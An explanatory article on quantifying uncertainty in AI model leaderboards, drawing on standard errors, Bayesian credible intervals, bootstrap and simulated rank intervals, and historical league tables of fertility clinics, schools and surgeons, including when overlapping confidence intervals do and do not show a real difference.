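# Ranking AI models with uncertainty: confidence sets and Bayesian methods for league tables

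## What a ranking of models estimates and why it is uncertain

A league table of AI models, or leaderboard, ranks models by a score, such as the share of test questions each model answered correctly or a rating computed from people's votes between models' answers. Companies use the ranking to choose a model, and developers cite it when they announce a record. But each score is based on a limited sample of questions or votes. Another sample of the same kind would give slightly different scores and, where models' scores are close, often a different order. A model's rank is therefore an estimate, subject to error.

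Statisticians took up this problem long before leaderboards of language models existed, because governments were publishing tables of schools, hospitals and fertility clinics. *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2013) describes the simplest version, which sorts schools by their pupils' average exam results. Another example in the paper ranks 266 English schools on exam results adjusted for their intake. About half the schools had a range of plausible values that included the overall average, so it was unclear from the data whether those schools were above or below it.

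### Scores and their errors

A *score* is the number that determines the order of the table. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed test) of 500 programming tasks, the score is the percentage of tasks a model completes. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a February 2026 snapshot of its leaderboard, which had 173 entries. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, or 396 of the 500 tasks.

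A model's score on those 500 tasks is mainly useful as an estimate of how it would do on other tasks like them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of tasks. The *true score* is the model's average over that population. A model with a true score of 80% might solve 391 tasks in one set of 500 and 408 in the next. The true score covers only the kind of task in the population, so adding programming tasks usually gives a closer estimate of the model's true score on programming but doesn't measure its other skills.

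The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance gap between the score and the true score. For questions with right and wrong answers,

standard error = √( s × (1 − s) / n )

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. With s = 0.8 and n = 500 this gives 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions. With 50 questions, the size of two of the fourteen benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined, a score of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points.

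The usual 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 400 correct answers out of 500, it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. The 95% describes how often the procedure works. If many researchers each drew 500 questions and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true score, but none of them would know whether theirs did.

The procedure needs a reasonably large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time in simulations with 100 questions. Very small tests can give nonsensical results. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that its true score is certainly 100%.

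Bayesian statistics handles that case better. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each true score is before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use one in which every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Combining the prior with the results gives the *posterior distribution*, which describes how plausible each true score is after the test. With this prior and right-or-wrong questions, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). A *credible interval* is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. After 20 correct answers out of 20, the middle 95% runs from about 84% to 99.9%. Someone who accepts the prior can say that the true score has a 95% probability of lying in that range, but a confidence interval does not justify such a statement. After 400 correct answers out of 500, the credible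 interval is about 76.3% to 83.3%, almost the same as the confidence interval, because this prior has little effect when there are 500 results.

The *bootstrap* replaces formulas with computation. It draws 500 results at random from the original 500, putting each one back before the next draw. Some questions turn up more than once and others not at all, so the recomputed score might be 78.6% or 81.0%. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the recomputed scores approximates the standard error. For a plain average this only reproduces the 1.8 points, and Evan Miller considers it unnecessary there. The bootstrap is more attractive for ranks, which have no such simple formula. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, by Hall and Miller (2009; Hugh Miller, not Evan), describes a procedure that resamples the data, re-estimates every score, sorts again,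 and records each competitor's place.

### From scores to ranks

A model's *true rank* is its place when models stand in order of true score. It is a simple count:

true rank = 1 + number of models with a higher true score

A model's rank is one plus the number of models better than it, so a model with three better ones is fourth. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, give an example with ties. Seven units with true values 4, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 6 have ranks 2, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3 and 1. This formula gives tied units the best place they could occupy. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, instead give them every place they could occupy, so the three units with value 3 each get the set {3, 4, 5}. They reason that the order among tied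 units is arbitrary, and that the slightest change in the true values could put any of them in any of those places. The worst place in the set is the total number of units minus the number with a lower true value, here 7 − 2 = 5.

A rank is a count, so it changes in whole steps. If two models have true scores of 80.0% and 80.1%, raising the weaker one by 0.05 points leaves their ranks unchanged, but raising it by 0.2 points swaps them. Where many models have similar scores, a small change can move a model past several others at once. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders completed 396 tasks each, the third-placed entry 394, the fourth 387, and three entries tied for fifth 384 each. The top seven entries are therefore within twelve tasks of each other, and the standard error at that level is about nine tasks. By contrast, a model 20 points ahead of its nearest rival would keep its rank through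 any error of ordinary size. The uncertainty of a rank thus depends as much on the distances to the other models as on the standard error of the score.

The same jump causes problems for the bootstrap. Two equally good models will nearly always differ a little in their observed scores by chance, and the resamples then scatter around that difference instead of around zero. Hall and Miller proved that the standard bootstrap can misstate the distribution of a rank when true scores are tied or nearly tied, and that more data does not fix this.

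### Ten equally good models

Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each answers its own set of 500 questions, so their errors are independent. Because the models are tied, each one's set of true ranks is 1 to 10. Each score has a standard error of 1.79 percentage points. How far apart will the best and worst scores be?

Engineers who monitor factory output use the same quantity, which they call d2. Minitab's help page *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* defines it as the average distance between the largest and smallest of N draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ten draws, O'Reilly's *Table of Control Chart Constants* gives 3.078. Multiplying this by the standard error of 1.79 points gives an average distance of 5.5 points.

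On average, then, the top model scores about 82.8% and the bottom one 77.2%, and a reader of the table cannot tell this ordering from a real one. If the ten models take the test again with fresh questions, the old winner has one chance in ten of coming first again, and its expected score falls back to 80%. This overstatement of the top score is known as the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the prize's value.

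The top of SWE-bench Verified is similar. Xu and colleagues resampled its tasks 5,000 times, using a bootstrap variant that handles ties better because it draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. The two leaders took 30.5% and 29.0% of the first places, and the third-placed entry took 26.4%. The middle 80% of each leader's places ran from first to sixth, and thirteen entries had ranges that included sixth place. They estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' score. The benchmark's record rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. The thirteen entries probably do differ in true score, unlike the ten imaginary models, but 500 tasks are too few to show how.

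*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) reports even wider ranges in a competition to detect hallucinations, or invented content, in the output of models that process images. Among the top five English entries, the 95% ranges for a rank were up to 15 places wide.

### Questions and votes

Leaderboards draw on two kinds of data, votes and results on fixed tests. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) mentions a well-known example of each: Chatbot Arena (now Arena), which collects votes, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by test results.

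Results on a fixed test form a grid with a row for each question and a column for each model. Because all the models answer the same questions, their errors are usually correlated, unlike those in the example above. An unusually hard set of questions lowers every score, and that shared part of the error cancels when an analyst subtracts one score from another. Miller gives the formula for the standard error of the difference between two models. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, this standard error falls from 2.5 points to 1.8 for two of the ten 80% models. With the same correlation between every pair, the average gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.9, which is still large enough to make one of these equally accurate models look like the best.

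For each vote, a person types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. These votes don't give each model a percentage correct, so analysts fit a score for each model to the record of wins and losses. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends on the difference between their scores. A model's true score is the value its fitted score would approach with unlimited votes of the same kind.

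The choice of voters is another source of error. *Whose Gold?* (2026) estimates that two models whose win rates differ by less than about 4.3 points have at least a 5% chance of trading places when a different pool of people does the judging. The six models in that study kept their order when the pool changed, but this was partly luck. In 28% of resamples of the judged items, at least one model held a different place in the two pools' leaderboards. A longer leaderboard, with more models close together, would be more likely to change order.

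### Three questions a reader may bring

Choosing between two models requires only the difference between their scores and its standard error, not the other entries in the table. If both models have a true score of 80% and each is tested on a separate set of 500 questions, their measured scores will differ by chance, but by no more than about 5 points 95% of the time.

A model's rank depends on how it compares with every other model, so in a table of 173 models it depends on 172 comparisons. If all 173 models were equally good and an analyst accepted a 5% risk of error in each comparison, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the model differs from eight or nine others on average. A trustworthy range of ranks therefore needs a stricter standard for each comparison, and a still stricter one if the ranges for all models must be right at once (simultaneous coverage) rather than just the range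 for one model chosen beforehand (marginal coverage).

Asking which model is best introduces selection, because the analyst picks the candidate by looking at the scores. In the ten-model example, the gap between the top and bottom models averages 5.5 points, more than the 5 points that would count as significant for a pair chosen in advance. An analyst who applies the two-model calculation to the top and bottom models will therefore find a "significant" difference in more than half of such tables, though no true difference exists. A sounder answer is a list of the models that the data cannot rule out as the best, which may be long when many models have similar scores.

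Bayesian calculations differ in the same way. Separate summaries of the same posterior include the probability that one model's true score exceeds another's, the distribution of one model's rank, and the probability that a given model is first.

The data may show which item ranks first without showing exactly where another ranks. Mogstad and colleagues rank five areas of the United States by a measure of children's upward mobility. At 95% confidence, only Linton can be first. Trenton, which has the third-highest estimate, ranks below Linton and above Albany, but the data cannot separate it from Gordon or Jordan, so it could be second, third or fourth.

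## Rank intervals by simulation, from clinic league tables onward

Simulation is one way to work out which ranks a hospital, school or model could truly hold. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) argued for it in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, because newspapers will rank published results however carefully an analyst presents them. Ranks are particularly sensitive to chance, but analysts had no straightforward way to put an interval around one until faster computers made simulation practical. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also argued that non-specialists would find a range of ranks easier to read than an interval on a statistical scale.

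Thomas Louis pointed out in the paper's printed discussion that he and Nan Laird had already published rank intervals for schools in 1989, and Goldstein and Spiegelhalter apologised for overlooking the work.

### The procedure

Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (1998), explain the method with three imaginary clinics. Clinic A has a success rate of 4% (95% confidence interval 3% to 5%), clinic B 5% (3% to 7%) and clinic C 6% (3% to 10%). The simulation has four steps:

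1. Represent each clinic's plausible true rates by a normal distribution centred on its estimate. The standard deviation is the standard error, which is 0.5 points for clinic A.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Rank the values drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, recording every clinic's rank each time.

In the first round Marshall and Spiegelhalter drew 4.69 for A, 6.36 for B and 7.85 for C, which put C first, B second and A third. The second round gave 4.01, 5.71 and 5.00, so B overtook C. After 10,000 rounds, the share of rounds in which a clinic took each place estimates the probability that the place is its true rank:

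| Clinic | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4%) | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| B (5%) | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| C (6%) | 70% | 21% | 9% |

The clinic that appears best therefore has a 70% chance of actually being the best. It also has a 9% chance of being the worst, because its estimate is the least precise of the three.

The published article swaps some of these numbers. It gives A a 9% chance of being first and C a 2% chance of being last, which the stated distributions rule out. A can lead only if the values drawn for B and C are both below about 4%. B's value is that low in about one round in six and C's, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, in about one in eleven, so A leads in only 2 or 3% of rounds. Calculating the probabilities from the three distributions gives the article's numbers with rows and columns exchanged, as in the table above, and leaves the 70% for clinic C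 unchanged.

With dozens of clinics, a full table of probabilities is hard to read. Marshall and Spiegelhalter instead sorted each clinic's 10,000 simulated ranks and reported the 5,000th, which is the median, and the 250th and 9,750th (the 2.5% and 97.5% points), which bound the 95% rank interval. Running more rounds makes the calculation more exact but doesn't narrow the interval, because its width comes from the limited number of patients.

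### Markov chains and the bootstrap

Drawing each clinic's rate separately assumes that the errors are independent. That is reasonable for clinics with different patients, but less so if the estimates share a source of error. In Marshall and Spiegelhalter's example, an analyst who adjusts too much or too little for patients' ages gets many clinics' rates wrong together.

Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms can handle this, because they draw from posterior distributions too complicated for a formula. Each draw is a set of plausible true scores, one for every unit, and reflects whatever dependence the statistical model contains. The analyst ranks the units within each set and summarises the ranks as before.

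Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used this method on teenage conception rates in 15 Scottish health board areas. They discarded the first 1,000 draws to let the algorithm settle and kept the next 5,000. They could place the Western Isles in the quarter of boards with the lowest rates, Highland and Lanark in the lower half, and four boards in the upper half. The other eight could have been in either half.

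Their second example concerned heart surgeons in New York State. In December 1990 the *New York Times* published a league table of hospital deaths after coronary bypass operations, and *Newsday* then used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain death rates for named surgeons. The state's 1993 report covered 87 surgeons, and Goldstein and Spiegelhalter analysed the first 17.

The state adjusted each surgeon's death rate for how ill the patients were. It divided the observed rate by the rate expected for those patients, then multiplied the result by the state average of 2.99%. One surgeon lost 5 of 613 patients, or 0.82%, against an expected rate of 2.36%. The adjusted rate was therefore 0.82 / 2.36 × 2.99%, or 1.04%.

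Three of the 17 surgeons differed significantly from the state average, two with higher mortality and one with lower. The rank intervals were very wide. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter estimated each surgeon's rate separately, they could assign only five to the upper or lower half of the table. With a shrinkage model, which pulls the estimates towards the average, they could confidently place only two in the bottom half.

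These results are relevant to a dispute about New York's figures. Critics had noted that 46% of surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other within a year, and took this as a sign of poor risk adjustment. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that such movement is inevitable among surgeons of broadly similar performance, even with perfect adjustment, so it is weak evidence against the state's method.

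The sets of scores to rank can also come from the bootstrap. In the discussion of the paper, Ian Langford and Alastair Leyland compared the bootstrap with the simpler simulation on the 17 surgeons. For the simpler simulation, they made 999 draws from normal distributions. For the bootstrap, they generated 999 new sets of deaths from a fitted model, refitted the model to each set, and used the resulting errors to vary the original estimates. The table shows five of the surgeons, where rank 1 is the lowest mortality.

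| Deaths / operations | Adjusted mortality | 95% rank interval, simple simulation | 95% rank interval, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 613 | 1.04% | 1–13 | 1–9 |
| 12 / 618 | 2.19% | 1–14 | 1–13 |
| 8 / 266 | 3.05% | 2–16 | 2–16 |
| 33 / 636 | 5.14% | 10–17 | 9–17 |
| 13 / 222 | 5.45% | 7–17 | 6–17 |

The two methods differed by at most one place at either end of an interval, except for the first surgeon in the table. The surgeon with the highest adjusted mortality might have been as good as sixth or seventh, because 222 operations are too few to establish a worse rank.

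Other discussants disagreed about what to do about such wide intervals. Rosemary Butler of the Department of Health said that information for the public has to be simple, and worried that the press would report any message about uncertainty as a claim that the tables were worthless. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought it unfortunate to choose what to publish based on the lowest common denominator. Rex Galbraith thought the wide intervals were a reason not to rank at all. He wanted readers to look at the level of performance, since a high rank does not guarantee a high level.

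### Simulated ranks for language models

For models that answer the same questions, the usual bootstrap resamples questions and keeps every model's result on each one, which preserves the correlation between the models' errors. Two models with equal scores can get different rank probabilities, because they may have solved different tasks. Xu and colleagues built their rank intervals for SWE-bench Verified this way, but each resample held 268 tasks instead of 500. Scores on 268 tasks vary about 1.4 times as much as scores on 500, which tends to widen the rank intervals.

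*Beyond statistical significance* (2025) uses 5,000 bootstrap resamples to rank six variants of three multilingual models by their average score across tasks. The leader came first in 99% of resamples and the runner-up came second in 97%. Third place was much less certain, with one variant taking it in 54% of resamples and another in 44%. A single rank interval for each variant would show that both could be third or fourth, but not that one was slightly more likely to be third.

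The simulated ranks also depend on what the analyst resamples. In the same study, the ranks stopped changing when the languages stayed fixed, because differences between languages were by far the largest source of variation. The 54% therefore describes a comparison in which other languages could have been chosen.

### Fifty-two fertility clinics

Marshall and Spiegelhalter's main analysis used figures from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics in the United Kingdom. The figures covered 25,730 treatments that 52 clinics began between April 1994 and March 1995. Overall, 14.5% of treatments led to a live birth. The HFEA adjusted each clinic's live birth rate for differences between patients, such as age, cause of infertility and number of previous treatments. The adjusted rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%.

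The clinics differed by more than chance. Eighteen of the 52 had a 95% confidence interval that excluded the national average, ten above it and eight below. If all 52 had been average, we would expect two or three such intervals. This makes the clinics a favourable case for ranking, unlike ten equally good models, whose order would be due to chance alone.

Even so, the 10,000 simulations gave mostly wide rank intervals. Marshall and Spiegelhalter could place all 18 of those clinics in the correct half of the table, but only five clinics in the top quarter and one in the bottom quarter.

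King's College Hospital was the only clinic whose rank interval lay entirely in the bottom quarter. It ranked 47th, with a rate of 8.6% on 1,453 treatments. Five clinics had lower rates, including Withington Hospital, which was last with 4.9%. But Withington's rate was based on only 147 treatments, too few to show that its true rank was in the bottom 13. Southmead General ranked sixth with 21.5%, but on only 82 treatments, and its interval extended into the lower half.

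Treating many patients did not guarantee a clinic a precise rank. Bourne Hall was 28th with a rate of 14.1% on 1,315 treatments, and its interval ran from 17th to 38th. The standard error formula gives its rate a fairly narrow margin of about 1.9 percentage points on either side, but 17 other clinics had rates within that range. Newham General's rank was even less certain because it had a middling rate and only 68 treatments. Colin Sanderson and Martin McKee noted in a commentary printed with the article that its true rank could be anywhere from 3rd to 50th.

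Marshall and Spiegelhalter also compared the results with the previous year's for the 47 clinics that appeared in both reports. Five clinics' rates had changed by a statistically significant amount, two for the better and three for the worse. Many more clinics had moved a long way in the table. Sheffield Fertility Centre dropped 22 places, although the fall of 4.2 percentage points in its rate was not significant. The three clinics that moved more than 23 places all had significant changes in their rates. NURTURE in Nottingham moved the most, rising 36 places after its rate increased by 13.6 percentage points.

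The correlation between the two years' rankings was 0.65, so the rankings were informative. A clinic near the top one year was likely to be in the upper part of the table the next. But the data could not support finer distinctions between clinics, or claims that those distinctions had changed.

A very small clinic could rank last by chance. The medical journal *BMJ* had identified a clinic in Norwich as the country's worst performer in 1993–94 because it had no live births, but it had carried out only 22 treatments. A clinic with a true success rate of 14% would have no live births in 22 treatments about 4% of the time.

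Sanderson and McKee suggested ordering such tables by something other than performance, such as geography, and printing each clinic's ranks for several recent years to show readers how unstable they were. The HFEA still receives requests for league tables, according to *Choose a Fertility Clinic*, a 2025 paper for its board by Ettinghausen, Cutting and colleagues. It keeps the data on its own website, with a page for each clinic, because clinics treat different groups of patients. HFEA's *Assumptions and Methodology for CaFC success rates* (2025) specifies 99.8% confidence intervals for success rates. If 52 clinics were all average, intervals at that level would wrongly single one out in about one year in ten.

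### What the probabilities mean

The statement that clinic C has a 70% chance of being best is Bayesian, so it depends on a prior. The simulation implicitly uses a flat prior, in which every possible true rate is equally plausible.

The connection follows from the formula for the normal distribution. If the true rate is θ and the standard error is s, the probability density of the estimate x is proportional to

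exp( −(x − θ)² / 2s² )

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior to give the posterior distribution. A flat prior is a constant, so it leaves the shape unchanged. As a function of θ, the formula is then a normal distribution centred on x with standard deviation s. Step 1 of the simulation uses these same distributions. Marshall and Spiegelhalter remark that the distributions could have a Bayesian interpretation, "although no subjective judgment has gone into their calculation".

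However, a separate flat prior for each clinic implies that the other clinics' results carry no information about what rate is plausible for this one. Chance has already spread the estimates further apart than the true rates, and the simulation adds the same amount of chance variation again. Shrinkage corrects for this extra spread. Without it, the simulated true scores of the ten equally good models, each with a standard error of 1.79 points, would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, although the real differences are zero.

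Marshall and Spiegelhalter tried a model with shrinkage but left it out of the article because it had little influence, which they attributed to the large number of treatments per clinic. This explanation is convincing for Bourne Hall, whose standard error was about 1 point. It is less convincing for Southmead, whose standard error of about 4.5 points was roughly equal to the standard deviation of the published rates across all 52 clinics. Much of an unusually high rate at a clinic that small could be luck.

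Such 95% intervals may not contain the true rank 95% of the time. In the discussion of the 1996 paper, Tom Snijders asked whether Goldstein and Spiegelhalter would dare to bet at 19 to 1 on theirs. They conceded that nobody had explored how often the rank intervals were right, and said they intended to check. Hall and Miller's later result on ties shows that the doubt was justified for the bootstrap. The intervals also apply to one clinic at a time. Even if each of the 52 had exactly a 95% chance of containing its clinic's true rank, we would still expect two or three to miss.

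## What overlapping intervals do and do not show

Most readers of a league table look at a chart that gives each model a score and a 95% confidence interval, and treat two models as tied if their intervals overlap. Researchers use this rule too. Schenker and Gentleman, in *On Judging the Significance of Differences by Examining the Overlap between Confidence Intervals* (2001), found more than 60 articles in 22 health science journals that used or recommended it. But the difference between two models can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap, although intervals that don't overlap do indicate a significant difference between that pair.

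### How strict the rule is

Suppose two models answer separate sets of questions, so that the errors in their scores are independent, and both scores have the same standard error s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s on either side of its score, so the intervals overlap unless the scores differ by more than 3.92s.

A direct test of the difference requires a smaller gap than the overlap rule does. If each score has standard error s and the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s. The difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s. For two models near 80% on 500 questions, that is 5.0 points, while the overlap rule requires 7.0. An analyst who relies on overlap will therefore call two models tied when their scores differ by between 5.0 and 7.0 points, although the direct test finds the difference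 significant.

The overlap rule therefore gives very few false alarms. A gap of 3.92s is 2.77 times the standard error of the difference, and the scores of two equally good models will differ by at least that much only about 0.6% of the time. *Contrasting Diversity Values* reports a similar result from simulations, in which 95% intervals from populations with equal means overlapped in 99.46% of 10,000 trials.

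The overlap rule misses more real differences than the direct test does. If the true gap between the two models is 7.1 points, the direct test will detect it 80% of the time and the overlap rule only 51%. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2009) gives a rough correction for people reading a chart. Two independent 95% intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from the score to the end of its interval) and the difference will still be significant.

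When the standard errors differ, the overlap rule requires a gap of 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is always larger than the 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²) required by the direct test. Wright, Klein and Wieczorek (2019), in *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations*, give an example from US commuting times. Workers' average travel time to work was 24.51 minutes in Colorado (standard error 0.19) and 24.11 minutes in Michigan (standard error 0.10). The 90% intervals overlap, since Colorado's starts at 24.20 and Michigan's ends at 24.27. But the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.75 minutes, which excludes zero.

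"Tied" is also too strong a word for models that the data cannot separate. If one model answers 40 of 50 questions correctly and another answers 33 of a different 50, their intervals overlap. Yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 percentage points in favour of the second model to 31 in favour of the first, which is little evidence that they are equal. Overlap also doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. With 500 questions each, a model at 80% overlaps with one at 84% and with one at 76%, but those two don't overlap with each other, which complicates sorting a table into tiers.

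### Goldstein and Healy's shorter intervals

Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, accepted that people would compare the bars on a chart and looked for bars that would give them the right answer. Their solution is to shorten the bars until non-overlap matches a 5% test. If each bar extends m standard errors on either side of the score, this requires

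m × (SE_A + SE_B) = 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

When the standard errors are equal, the left side is 2ms and the right side is 2.77s, so m is 1.39. Each bar is then an 83.4% confidence interval, about 0.7 times as long as the usual 95% interval. Goldstein gives the same factor of 0.7 for comparing two of the 266 English schools in his chart.

The right value of m changes with the standard errors. If one is three times the other, m has to be 1.55, and bars of 1.39 standard errors would give false alarms 8% of the time instead of 5%. In a table with many different standard errors, no single m is right for every pair. Goldstein and Healy therefore choose the m that makes the *average* false alarm rate over all pairs equal to 5%. For each pair the rate is

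2 × [1 − Φ( m × (SE_A + SE_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²) )]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A computer can try different values of m until the average comes out right.

Wright and colleagues calculate m for Arizona, Colorado and Wyoming, whose standard errors are 0.15, 0.19 and 0.50 minutes. With a target of 10%, m is 1.25. The false alarm rate is then 8.0% for Arizona and Colorado, whose standard errors are similar, and 11.9% for Arizona and Wyoming, whose standard errors are far apart. On a leaderboard, the rate would be higher for comparisons between an established model with plenty of data and a new model with little, which are often the comparisons readers care about.

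### Schools that the data could not separate

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied these intervals to exam results in their 1996 paper, starting with the 1993 and 1994 A-level results (exams that pupils in England take at about 18) of the non-selective state schools in one local education authority. The schools were small for this purpose, with between 8 and 81 candidates a year and an average of 44. Using both years' results, they could separate one school from the top six and another from the top four, but no other pair. They could not separate any schools by how much their results had changed between the two years.

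Those results did not account for differences in the pupils each school had admitted. A larger analysis of 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges adjusted for the students' earlier results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The correlation between the raw and adjusted averages was only 0.59, and some institutions with low raw averages had fairly high adjusted ones.

But the fairer ranking was not much more precise. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter drew the intervals for a random sample of 75 institutions and estimated that about two-thirds of the pairs overlapped. If all 75 had been equally good, about 95% of pairs would have overlapped, so the institutions clearly did differ. But the differences were too small, compared with the errors, to support most of the ordering. They thought such a ranking could help to pick out institutions at the extremes for further study, but should not serve as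 a final judgment on any of them.

They could also "see little justification" for the common alternative of checking whether each school's interval includes the overall average, because the average has no special status in a comparison between two schools. Suppose the average score in a table of models is 75%, and two models score 78% and 72% on separate sets of 500 questions. Their 95% intervals, 74.4% to 81.6% and 68.1% to 75.9%, both include the average, but the 6-point gap between the models is significant, at 2.2 standard errors.

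Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and infer that two models differ because only one is significantly above average. A third model scores 79% and its interval starts at 75.4%, so it is "significantly above average" while the model with 78% is not. The 1-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The average is an even worse reference point on a leaderboard than in a table of schools, because it depends on which models are entered. Ten weak new entries would lower it, and some models would become significantly better than average without any change in their own results.

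### Comparing many pairs

Goldstein and Healy's intervals suit a parent who is choosing between two local schools and ignores the rest of the chart. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter note that even a choice among three would generally need wider intervals. Someone who scans the whole chart for bars that don't overlap is in effect testing every pair.

Ten equally good models form 45 pairs. With a 5% false alarm rate for each pair, an analyst will wrongly separate 2.25 pairs on average, and about 63% of such tables will contain at least one false separation. Separating models only when their 95% intervals don't overlap reduces the average to 0.25 and the share of tables with a false separation to about 15%. This rule is stricter only because it adds the arms of the two intervals together, and it doesn't get stricter as the table grows. If all 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified were equally good and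 their errors independent, the overlap rule would yield about 83 false separations among the 14,878 pairs. Arena's published rank ranges have the same problem, because they also come from comparing score intervals across a whole table.

Hochberg, Weiss and Hart's *On Graphical Procedures for Multiple Comparisons* describes bars that limit the chance of any two equally good models in a chart appearing separated. For ten models with equal and independent errors, these bars must extend about 2.24 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so they are longer than 95% intervals.

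The choice of correction can change whether two intervals overlap. In Wright and colleagues' commuting data, intervals for a single comparison separate Colorado from Maine. Intervals corrected for comparing Colorado with all 50 other entries (the other states and Washington, DC) are much longer, and Colorado's overlaps with those of Maine, Hawaii and Rhode Island. Even these corrected intervals only approximate direct tests, which separate Colorado from all three states after correction for the same 50 comparisons.

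### Two models that answer the same questions

So far the errors have been independent, but on most benchmarks the models answer the same questions and therefore share part of their error. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 questions right and model B gets 390. If the two had answered separate questions, the 2-point gap would have a standard error of 2.6 points and a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of about 0.8, below the 1.96 needed for significance.

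Now suppose they answered the same questions. Both were right on 386 and wrong on 96. Only A was right on 14, and only B was right on 4. The gap comes entirely from the 18 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A 14–4 split would be unusual if the models were equally good.

The general formula for the variance of the difference on one question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

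The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Here it is the share of questions that both got right minus the product of their scores: 0.772 − 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.148. The variances are 0.160 and 0.1716, so

Var(A − B) = 0.160 + 0.1716 − 0.296 = 0.0356

Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.84 points, a third of the earlier figure, and raises the z-score to about 2.4. With only 18 informative questions, the normal approximation slightly understates the p-value, giving 1.8%. An exact sign test, which calculates the probability that 18 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14–4, gives 3.1%, which is also below 5%.

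The scores alone don't show any of this. If A had been the only one right on 60 questions and B on 50, the scores would still be 400 and 390 and the two 95% intervals would be the same, but the z-score would be about 0.95.

The correlation in the example, about 0.89, is unusually high and is more plausible for two versions of one model than for two unrelated models. Wang (2025) measured the paired errors of more than 100,000 model pairs across many benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. When each model answers each question once, the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 for models with similar scores. The table shows how much the required gap changes for two models near 80% on 500 questions.

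| Criterion | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 95% intervals do not overlap | 7.0 points |
| 5% test, separate questions | 5.0 points |
| 5% test, same questions, correlation 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| 5% test, same questions, correlation 0.9 | 1.6 points |

In the typical case, two models differ significantly once each score lies outside the other's 95% interval, even though the intervals overlap by half their length. The false alarm rate of the overlap rule falls to about one in 11,000. Wang's rule of thumb holds on SWE-bench Verified, where the top seven entries are within 2.4 points of each other. A typical pair among them would not differ significantly even in a paired comparison, but two entries that solve nearly the same tasks might.

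Pairing removes only part of the error because, as Miller points out, the covariance comes from questions that are easy or hard for both models, not from the randomness in each model's answers. Averaging several answers to each question reduces that randomness. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models near 50% need a gap of 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

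*Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) reports a study in which 473 published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine adjusted a figure until they judged two means to be just significantly different. Many had severe misconceptions about error bars, and they did not appreciate how much it matters whether the means are independent or come from repeated measurements of the same subjects.

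### Why one bar per model is not enough

Shorter bars can't fully solve the problem, because the right length depends on which two models the reader compares. When two models have equal standard errors and their errors have correlation ρ, Goldstein and Healy's multiplier becomes 1.96 × √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 1.39 for independent errors, 0.98 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.44 for ρ = 0.9.

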